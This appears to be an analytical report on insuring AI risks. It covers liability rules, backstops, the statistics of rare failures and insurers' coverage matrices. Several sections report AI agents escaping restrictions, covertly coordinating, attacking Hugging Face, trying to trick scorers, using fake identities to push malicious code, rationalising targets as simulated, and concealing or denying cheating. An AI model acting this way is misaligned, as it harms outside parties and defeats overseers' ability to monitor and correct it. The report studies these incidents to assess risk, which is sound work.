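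*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout's 2024 paper, proposes similar rules for frontier developers. They would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define one by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the involvement of a weapon or critical infrastructure. Liability for such an event would have three features:

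- It would be strict, which is the legal term for no-fault liability.
- It would be exclusive, so victims would claim only against the developer, even if a customer or supplier had contributed. One insurer could then cover the whole risk, and fewer lawsuits would follow.
- It would have a cap, because insurers can't sell unlimited cover at a price anyone would pay.

Bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a liability cap may reduce a developer's reason to be careful less than it seems to. Trout would require insurance and set the cap well above what developers could pay from their own assets. He doubts that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers any more careful, though it might make them do less. That 2024 figure is 100 times the $2 billion of insurance in his later mandate, so $2 billion of insurance would leave most of the liability uncovered. Trout and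 colleagues mention that such a gap could be filled by making the other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt one can't.

The nuclear industry also shows how a mutual can enforce safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators realized how much damage to their own plants they hadn't insured against, so they backed their new inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a mutual now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual's members must also belong to INPO, and those with better safety pay lower premiums. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

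Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents such as partial meltdowns have since declined sharply. How much insurance contributed is hard to tell, because government regulation and plant operators' fear of another accident also played a part. Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect than AI models in some respects. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas an AI developer may release several models a year, and people can misuse them anywhere.

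### Disasters too large to insure

Even a capped and layered system can't compensate anyone for human extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address such risks by awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that something far worse could have happened. If an AI agent escaped from a test and did $1 million of damage, a jury might order the developer to pay much more than that.

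In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout objects that smaller accidents of the right kind may not precede a catastrophe. He proposes that the government charge developers a fee in advance, based on the risk they create. Like a pollution tax, the fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk, even though no payout could follow the worst outcome. He argues that this would cause less litigation than punitive damages and make it clearer to developers what to fix, if someone can price the risk accurately.

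The government would return the money to the industry as funding for safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. In its standard form, a project that receives contributions c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others. It doesn't determine how large the fee should be. In his 2025 paper, Trout suggests that prediction markets might help the government set the fee, but says they need considerable work first.

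### Allen's four proposals

Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS in September 2026, also recommends a government backstop, but mainly because he worries that American businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. He makes four proposals.

Allen would begin with a national database of AI incidents, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, as pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, and would receive some legal protection in return. A separate law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Allen puts the database first because it is cheap and the other proposals depend on its data.

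He also wants state insurance regulators to form a working group with federal agencies. The group would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the losses that businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's made insurers declare this for cyber risks from 2019.

The backstop would follow the nuclear model, and Congress would prepare it in stages as loss data arrived. Allen says the law must define a qualifying AI catastrophe in advance, including how large the losses must be and which official certifies it. He points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. He argues that if private insurers manage without help, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. This overlooks moral hazard,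 because companies may take more risk once they know the government would pay for a disaster.

Finally, governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organisations in a trial that starts in July 2027, and a draft bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to hire one. This proposal could be directly relevant to catastrophic risk, because the federal draft would have the verifier assess a developer's whole safety framework.

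Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but verifiers would still depend on fees from those companies. Allen discloses that the paper was funded by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of these verifiers.

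### Whether private cover would weaken public regulation

If a mutual or pool inspected frontier developers well, politicians might see less need for a public regulator. Government agencies would then hire fewer experts and gain less experience. Trout calls this a "very warranted concern" and says a full answer would need a separate paper. A private insurer also has narrower duties than a regulator. It answers to its owners and looks mainly at harms that could lead to a claim, so it may ignore damage spread thinly across society or hard to trace to one company.

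Trout replies that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. An industry polices itself more seriously when it expects the government to step in if self-policing fails. Insurers can share incident data with public agencies and try out safety measures that later become law, as happened with airbags. Trout also responds to the worry that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability, citing a study of American legal reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found that the insurance lobby had surprisingly little influence.

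The nuclear case supports his reply only where a capable regulator already exists. INPO could threaten to take its warnings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to act on them. An AI mutual would have less power over a member that refused to change if no public agency could restrict or shut down a dangerous system.

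## Whether a low error rate says anything about catastrophic risk

Until frontier developers buy the kind of catastrophe cover Trout proposes, the only AI insurance prices a safety coalition could use are for performance guarantees and fairly small liability policies. A cheap guarantee suggests that a model rarely misses its performance target. The coalition would want to know whether it also suggests that the developer is unlikely to cause a disaster.

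A low error rate may not help estimate catastrophic risk. Disasters may be too rare for anyone to measure their frequency, they may have different causes from ordinary errors, or the contract may not cover them. More testing helps only if the test conditions resemble those of a disaster, and if the policy limit is low, even a perfect estimate of the risk barely changes the premium.

### How little a clean record proves

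Suppose a developer sends its model a million test requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the requests are independent and the true chance of a dangerous answer is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^1,000,000. For a p of 3 in a million, that is

(1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ 5%

A test of a million requests with no dangerous answers rules out only failure rates above about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure. If people send the model a billion requests, it could give about 3,000 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

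The insurer of a battery guarantee has a much easier task. A test on 10,000 batteries would turn up about 200 errors if the true rate were 2% and about 400 if it were 4%, so the insurer could easily tell the two rates apart.

Years without a disaster are even less informative. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a careless developer has a 1% chance. Their chances of getting through ten years without one are

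careful developer: 0.999^10 ≈ 99.0%

careless developer: 0.99^10 ≈ 90.4%

A decade without a catastrophe is only about 1.09 times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An insurer that initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless would, after such a decade, put the chance that it was careful at 52%. The ratio would reach 20 only after about 330 years without a catastrophe. Five similar developers could accumulate those years in 66, but only if their technology stayed equally dangerous throughout.

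Even past incidents can be hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

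Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. An insurer couldn't use either figure as the chance that a customer's AI agent will break into someone's system, because all four incidents arose under the same unusual conditions. One evaluation partner had built all the tests and had told Claude that it had no internet access, when it had been given access by mistake. The real chance depends mostly on how often customers create conditions like these.

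### When the tests don't resemble the disaster

The payments used to test a fraud detector usually look much like the ones it will check next month. But someone who wants to misuse a model will look for requests the testers missed.

Suppose a model refuses all dangerous requests except those with one odd kind of wording, which appears in one of every ten million ordinary requests. A test with a million ordinary requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time and share it, so the failure rate is one in ten million for the general public and 100% for the attacker. The weighting method that Singh and colleagues applied could correct for this only if the test data included the odd wording and the insurer knew how often attackers would use it.

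A developer can make the test more realistic by hiring people to attack the model. The result then depends on how skilled they are and how long they keep trying. If a team of experts tries for two weeks and fails, that is useful evidence about the model's defences, but an insurer can't convert it into a yearly probability the way it can with a battery model's error rate.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

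Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 96% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, but otherwise does something harmful in 1% of tasks. The tests would show a rate of

4% × 1% = 0.04%

If the model never suspected a test in real use, its rate there would be 1%, which is 25 times the rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would give the insurer a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, but not of the rate in real use.

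Better tests could reduce this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts the tested models couldn't reliably tell apart from real use, but the study still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

### Two developers with the same error rate

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one sell equally accurate models. An insurer would charge both the same for an accuracy guarantee, because accuracy doesn't measure how careful a developer is about catastrophic risk. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and that the chance of causing one each year is 0.1% for the careful developer and 1% for the careless one. The expected harm is then $100 million a year for the careful developer and $1 billion a year for the careless one.

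Now let each buy a policy that does cover the catastrophe, with a limit of $15 million, the same as Mosaic's limit. Even if the insurer somehow knew the true risks, it would expect to pay only

careful developer: 0.1% × $15 million = $15,000 a year

careless developer: 1% × $15 million = $150,000 a year

Without loadings, the premiums would differ by $135,000. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's formula, with the same loadings as in the battery example, gives premiums of $34,350 and $343,500, a difference of about $309,000. If the careless developer could reduce its risk to 0.1% by spending $50 million a year on safety, the benefit to society would be 18 times the cost, but the developer would recover less than 1% of that cost through a lower premium.

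The table shows the effect of raising the limit, again without loadings. The last column compares the difference in expected claims with the $900 million difference in expected harm.

| Policy limit | Expected claims, careful developer | Expected claims, careless developer | Difference | Share of difference in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $15,000 | $150,000 | $135,000 | 0.015% |
| $25 million | $25,000 | $250,000 | $225,000 | 0.025% |
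| $2 billion | $2 million | $20 million | $18 million | 2% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $900 million | 100% |

The share of a difference in harm that the premium reflects equals the policy's limit divided by the damage. Armilla's liability policy has a limit of up to $25 million, and Trout's narrow mandate would require about $2 billion in coverage. If a catastrophe caused about $100 billion in damage, even the mandated coverage would leave 98% of the difference in harm out of the premium.

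Whatever the policy's limit, the careless developer's expected claims are ten times the careful developer's. A low limit therefore weakens the incentive to be safe, but the price can still reflect the difference in risk. If an insurer quoted a separate price for catastrophe cover and had good grounds for it, outsiders could learn a lot even from a $15 million policy. But one premium usually covers many risks. If the whole policy costs about $1 million, outsiders can't tell whether an extra $135,000 reflects a higher risk of catastrophe or more customers who might sue.

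A low limit also gives the insurer little reason to measure the true risks. A thorough examination of a frontier developer's safeguards might cost $500,000, more than three times what the insurer expects to pay each year for the careless developer's catastrophes. The insurer also has no reason to estimate how far the damage from a disaster would exceed the limit, since it pays $15 million whether the damage is $20 million or $100 billion.

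### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses and had meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack. Investigators at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task. The agents' main aim was to learn how an automated scorer would grade them so that they could trick it.

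The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded some of its private code. Impossible tasks were an important cause. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

An accuracy guarantee would not have paid for any of this. Suppose OpenAI had promised a customer that the model would solve at least 60% of such tasks. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They didn't rely on this method because they expected the scorer to check how they got each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the answers would have counted. Using the method could therefore have raised the model's score and made a payout less likely.

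The guarantee wouldn't have helped Hugging Face for two other reasons. Hugging Face wasn't the customer in this imaginary contract, so it couldn't have made a claim. The model behind most of the attack was also an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A liability policy might have covered a claim from Hugging Face, if its wording didn't exclude the attack.

Later that month, AISI discovered a smaller incident in its own tests, in which it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

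Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie between 11% and 35%. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

An accuracy guarantee would also have missed this incident. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, so a success rate would have measured how often they got it, not how. The parties could instead write a contract in which the developer promises that no more than 1% of runs will include actions beyond the agent's instructions. Mythos 5 would have exceeded that limit by a wide margin, but a contract that reimburses losses would still have paid little or nothing because the attack failed. An index contract, with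 a fixed payment for each percentage point above 1%, would have paid.

Both incidents happened under conditions that customers don't normally have. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had run its test without the safeguards in its products. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of test, the rate fell by a factor of as much as 100 or more with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An insurer that used the original rate to price cover for ordinary customers would overcharge them.

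It is also unclear how much the models' conduct depended on believing that a situation was only a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The illustration above assumed that suspicion makes a model behave better, but here it may have served as an excuse to behave worse. An insurer therefore doesn't know whether to adjust a test result up or down.

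Newer models behaved better in this setting. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of being tested. The answer matters a lot for pricing because better training should also reduce misconduct when customers use the models, whereas awareness of being tested might not.

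A model can also become more useful as it becomes less restrained. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, reports that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One did extra exercises in respecting boundaries and accepting failure. The other skipped these exercises and was penalized for asking unnecessary questions. In tests, the version without the exercises respected boundaries slightly less, though the difference was within normal variation. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. An insurer that looked only at usefulness would have preferred the version Anthropic released.

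### Small failures as warnings

Some small failures are warnings of large ones, an idea with a long history in insurance. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, published the ratios behind what became known as the accident pyramid. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 similar accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none. If they all have the same causes, a factory can learn how to prevent serious injuries by studying its near misses, which are far more common.

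OpenAI had near misses for two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task it couldn't complete without internet access, and it tried to get access through a piece of internal software. Within a week, other agents were using the same software to leave each other notes. By 26 May, agents had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the software out of service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

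OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The records, unlike the model's accuracy, would have given an insurer that saw them in June good reason to raise its price or demand changes.

A company can also track small failures that reveal little about its risk of a large one. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that BP had relied heavily on its improving injury rate, mistaking it for evidence that the company was controlling the risk of a major accident. Injury rates mostly reflect events such as falls and cuts. Handrails and gloves can reduce these, but they don't prevent a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City.

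BP had a better warning in its own records. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same vent had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents. These leaks were much rarer than minor injuries, but they shared a cause with the disaster.

A fraud detector's mistakes, like the falls and cuts at BP's refineries, are easy to count and worth reducing, but their causes have little to do with how someone might misuse a frontier model or how an agent might escape control. An agent's attempt to get around its restrictions is more like a leak of flammable vapour. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions in similar ways, first to exchange notes and later to attack another company.

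Even a count of the right warnings can mislead. As a rough guide,

yearly risk ≈ number of warning events × chance that one becomes a disaster

If a developer's agents break out of their restrictions 1,000 times a year, and each incident has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If more capable agents raise that chance to one in 100,000, the risk becomes 1%, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. The careful and careless developers in the earlier example could have the same number of incidents.

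For example, in OpenAI's records of one training run for the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* makes a similar argument about cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through an action outside the task or against its rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests, but more capable models didn't clearly try more or less often. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. An insurer would therefore have to record the number of incidents, how serious each one was, and how close it came to causing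 harm.

### Which measurements could carry a signal

Ordinary accuracy can provide some evidence about the risk of one kind of catastrophe, widespread system failure, because one faulty update could make many products miss their guaranteed metrics at once. The price of a guarantee may partly reflect this risk, but only for losses up to the policy limit. Insurers would have to measure other things to assess the risks of misuse and loss of control.

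Insurers could begin with how a model behaves when a test gives it both a reason and an opportunity to break the rules. Such tests make up for the shortage of real events by creating that situation repeatedly. In simulations that Anthropic ran for its September assessment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and about 31% for another model, Opus 5. The margin of error for Mythos 5 is about six percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. An insurer could use results like these to rank models but not to calculate a premium, because, as Hinton points out, Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

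The detection method can greatly change the measured error rate. Anthropic's software for reviewing its models' actions together with their written reasoning flagged about 1% of the actions in the incidents. It had treated Claude's repeated claims that it was in a simulation as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and gave the software only the users' messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. An insurer comparing two developers would have to apply the same detection method to both.

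Asking the models wasn't a reliable way to detect cheating either. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, they didn't consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Many had also left it out of their written reasoning.

Insurers could also test safeguards. Anthropic checked the filters from one of its released models, Fable 5, against the three main incidents in its September assessment and found that they would have blocked all three. This is useful evidence about Fable 5's customers, who have the filters switched on, but the filters were off in the original tests and so couldn't have protected anyone there. Hinton concludes that underwriters should ask which controls were running during an incident, since a developer could truthfully list controls on a form even if it had disabled them when they mattered.

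A developer's response to an alarm is easier to check. AISI's agents misbehaved from 25 to 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of its security team noticing unusual traffic. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July. The incidents differed greatly in scale, so the comparison isn't fair, but an insurer could run unannounced drills and time each developer's response. Response times matter because they affect the chance that a warning event becomes a disaster, which a count of incidents doesn't measure.

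These measurements are less informative about misuse. Expert testers can find out how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model and whether the developer notices them trying, but they can't tell an insurer how many people will attempt an attack in the coming year, or how many of them have the other skills and materials needed.

Better incident records would at least help with loss of control. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. Insurers would also need to know how many tasks the agents performed and under what conditions. But if premiums rose with the number of reported incidents, developers would have a reason to stop looking for them. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it went back to transcripts that its first scan had missed; otherwise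 it would have reported three. An insurer would therefore have to check how thoroughly each developer searches before treating a low count as evidence that incidents are rare.

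## What insurers cover and exclude in practice

A premium can reflect a risk only if the policy covers it. A policy may explicitly cover an AI risk (affirmative cover) or explicitly rule it out (an exclusion). Many policies do neither, which insurers call silent cover. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. If a liability policy covers misleading statements but doesn't mention chatbots, it is unclear whether it would pay such a claim.

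### A matrix of 55 threats and 26 products

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Leung and colleagues mapped these positions across the market by pairing 55 threats with 26 insurance products and coding each of the 1,430 pairs. The threats include drift, deepfake fraud and hallucination (false model output presented as fact). The products comprise 14 that advertise AI cover, six ordinary kinds of business insurance, and six exclusions that insurers attach or are expected to attach to other policies.

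The evidence came from insurers' web pages and press releases, regulatory filings, and the trade press. The researchers coded a cell affirmative if an insurer's page named the threat or used a general phrase that plausibly included it. For example, "AI agent failure" could count as cover for an agent that misuses its tools. If a product was itself an exclusion, they coded every threat within its wording as excluded. When the only evidence was a single press report, they coded the cell silent.

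Three people coded each cell independently. They used language models to find sources and check for consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. They discussed disagreements, and if they still couldn't agree, they used the more cautious code, such as "silent" instead of "affirmative".

| Code | Cells | Share of all cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
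| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | Not counted |

Many of the 969 empty cells are pairs that make little sense, such as drift and a policy that pays for responding to deepfakes.

Munich Re's aiSure has 12 affirmative cells, including hallucination, drift, bias, copyright infringement, poisoned training data and jailbreaks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, has 44, and a cyber insurance endorsement (an amendment to a policy) from the insurer Coalition has 41.

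These counts measure what insurers advertise. Suppose an insurer advertises cover for hallucination, but its contract pays only when the error rate passes 5%, caps the payment at $100,000 and excludes medical advice. The coders would still mark the cell affirmative. Insurers have much more reason to advertise what they cover than the conditions, so most of the errors probably overstate the cover. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their affirmative counts as an upper limit and expect that coding signed contracts would produce substantially lower counts.

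The limit applies only to cover that explicitly mentions AI. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI may also pay for an AI loss, and Munich Re could write a guarantee for one client without mentioning the guarantee on its public pages.

The number of affirmative cells is also a poor measure of how much protection a product gives. One broad phrase can produce dozens of affirmative codes, while a guarantee tied to a particular metric produces few, however reliably it pays. The affirmative share also depends on which threats are listed. Ten of the 55 threats concern "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, and aiSure has no code for any of them. Removing those ten rows would raise its affirmative share from 22% to 27%.

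### Where a catastrophe would appear in the matrix

Most of the threats come from security catalogues, mainly those published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and MITRE, an American research organisation. These catalogues help companies protect the AI systems they build or use, so most rows describe attacks on such a system or ways it could fail at work.

No row is about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or about mass casualties. The table shows the rows closest to misuse, loss of control and widespread system failure, and how many products Leung and colleagues coded as affirmative for each.

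| Threat in the matrix | Products with affirmative cover | aiSure |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | 6 | Affirmative |
| AI offensive operations | 3 | No position |
| Rogue agents | 5 | No position |
| Cascading failure | 7 | No position |
| Dependence on a few foundation models | 0 | No position |

The aiSure guarantee in the jailbreak row covers the rate of successful attacks, not the harm they do to others. If a vendor promises that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, an attempt that makes the model swear counts the same as one that produces instructions for a nerve agent. The customer could recover its own losses if the rate went above 1%, but the guarantee would pay nothing to the victims of an attack.

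The "rogue agents" row is the closest to loss of control. The five products with affirmative codes come from Armilla, AIUC, Coalition, Testudo and Apollo. Their public wording could include an agent that deletes a client's records against instructions. The affirmative code doesn't distinguish such an agent, which someone could still switch off, from loss of control, where nobody can stop or correct the system.

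Even the broader AI policies have low limits compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives a range of $2 million to $50 million for standalone AI liability policies. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Prospectuses list remote dangers as well as likely ones, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. But Anthropic also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover. That settlement, in a case with no physical injuries, was 30 times the highest limit in PYMNTS's range.

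### One faulty model and many claims

Leung and colleagues also judged several threats by the six criteria for insurability. The last column refers to a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that other companies build their products on.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Drift | Dependence on a few foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss happens by chance | Met | Met | Met |
| Insurer can estimate its odds and size | Met | Met | Partly met |
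| Losses are independent | Met | Met | Not met |
| Largest loss has a ceiling | Met | Met | Not met |
| A workable premium exists | Met | Met | Not met |
| Policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose | Met | Met | Met |

A failure at a model provider still happens by chance, because customers don't control the provider and so can't cause the failure or choose when it occurs. Insurers can partly estimate the odds from reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish on past faults, but large faults have been rare. The main problem for insurers is that a single fault reaches every customer at once.

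In Gen Re's example of a shared coding assistant, an attacker caused the losses, but a routine update could also cause losses at thousands of companies whose products use the same model. If the update makes the model misread dates, a contract-review tool misses deadlines, a travel assistant books the wrong flights and a medical note-taking tool records the wrong day for an operation. Insurers then receive claims in the same week from separately owned companies in different industries.

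Correlation can make cover much more expensive even when each customer's own risk stays the same. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 5,000 such companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. Expected claims are $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will have fewer than 75 claims in nearly every year, so it needs about $25 million of capital beyond what it expects to pay. If one fault causes all the losses, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a bill of $5 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs another $4.95 billion. At a yearly capital cost of 6%, the premium per policy before other expenses is

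independent losses: $10,000 + 6% × $25 million ÷ 5,000 = $10,300

one shared cause: $10,000 + 6% × $4.95 billion ÷ 5,000 = $69,400

Testing one company's product would give the insurer the same 1% in both cases. To decide which premium to charge, it has to know which model each customer uses, and CSIS reports that insurers can't see this.

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which, like model failures, can cause many claims at once, but a hurricane is easier to identify. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure might begin with a small change in behaviour, a security flaw in the provider's systems, or a regulator's order to withdraw the model.

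The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has the same concern. In a report described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, it warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries, and that the way such losses accumulate is hard to model with existing methods.

Leung and colleagues overstate how independent hallucination and drift losses are. One of their examples of a provider failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain kinds of questions. This would count as ordinary, insurable hallucination if it affected one customer, but as uninsurable concentration if it affected thousands. Drift can also affect many customers at once. The pandemic changed how people booked hotels everywhere, so any fraud detector that relied on earlier booking habits could have failed in the same month as Munich Re's client's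 did.

No public product in the study covers losses from a provider's failure across many policyholders. An insurer that backs guarantees for single products can still limit its own exposure. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re sets a limit for each aiSure guarantee, charges by volume of use and requires regular reports, which could help it notice when several clients' models start to get worse together. Losses above the limits stay with the clients and their customers.

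### Seven products for a threat with no recorded incidents

*Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper by Leung, Zhang and two co-authors also dated June 2026, matched the matrix's 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. According to Leung and colleagues' summary of the results, the number of products covering a threat had little to do with how often the threat appeared in the records. Seven products have affirmative codes for drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three have them for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

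Munich Re has suffered several losses from drift, so the evidence above does not show that insurers are selling cover for a harmless problem and neglecting a real one. The hotel-booking case of 2020 predates the period the companion paper studied, but it shows why such losses rarely become public: outsiders heard about it because an underwriter mentioned it in an interview years later.

The databases depend on people noticing an incident and choosing to report it. MIT's incident tracker, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database, includes a caveat that voluntary reporting creates some sampling bias. A fall in a fraud detector's catch rate from 90% to 84% appears only in company records, so it is less likely to be reported than a fake video of a politician, which is made to be seen. Reports also usually describe effects rather than causes such as drift. If a lender's model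 began to refuse good applicants because the economy had changed, a journalist might describe the problem as bias.

The most common harms in AI incident databases differ from those in lawsuits. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, researchers at the American institute RAND, examined both kinds of record for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, gives their main figures. Misinformation and deepfakes made up 599 of 713 generative AI incidents (84%), but 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. A liability insurer that relied on incident counts would expect too many claims over deepfakes and too few over copyright.

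A large collection of incidents can help show whether an insurer has overlooked any kind of loss. Xu and colleagues could fit all but one of 10,037 public cyber incidents into their pricing categories for AI agents. They warn against using those incidents to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims, because nobody knows how many agents were in use or how many failures went unreported.

There is a stronger case that deepfake cover is too thin. In 2024 criminals used a fake video conference to trick the engineering firm Arup into transferring $25 million. Leung and colleagues explain that a dedicated deepfake policy may pay for the response to such a fraud, but whether the victim recovers the stolen money depends on the wording of its crime insurance. The zero for drift most likely reflects unreported failures. It doesn't show whether seven products are too many, since the matrix doesn't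 show how many policies each insurer has sold.

The same database might also contain no incidents of mass harm from an AI-assisted biological attack, but probably because none had happened. People would notice such an attack, even if investigators never proved that AI had helped.

Insurers' claims records could help settle the question about drift. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage or require insurers to report how many AI policies they have, the premiums they collect and their loss ratios. If insurers also reported separate figures for drift, outsiders could see whether the seven products pay claims for it.

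### Exclusions since January 2026

Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can attach them to general liability policies. According to Hinton's account of the RAND report, the exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) caused by generative AI. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a gas heater and a customer was burned, a policy with such an exclusion would probably not pay.

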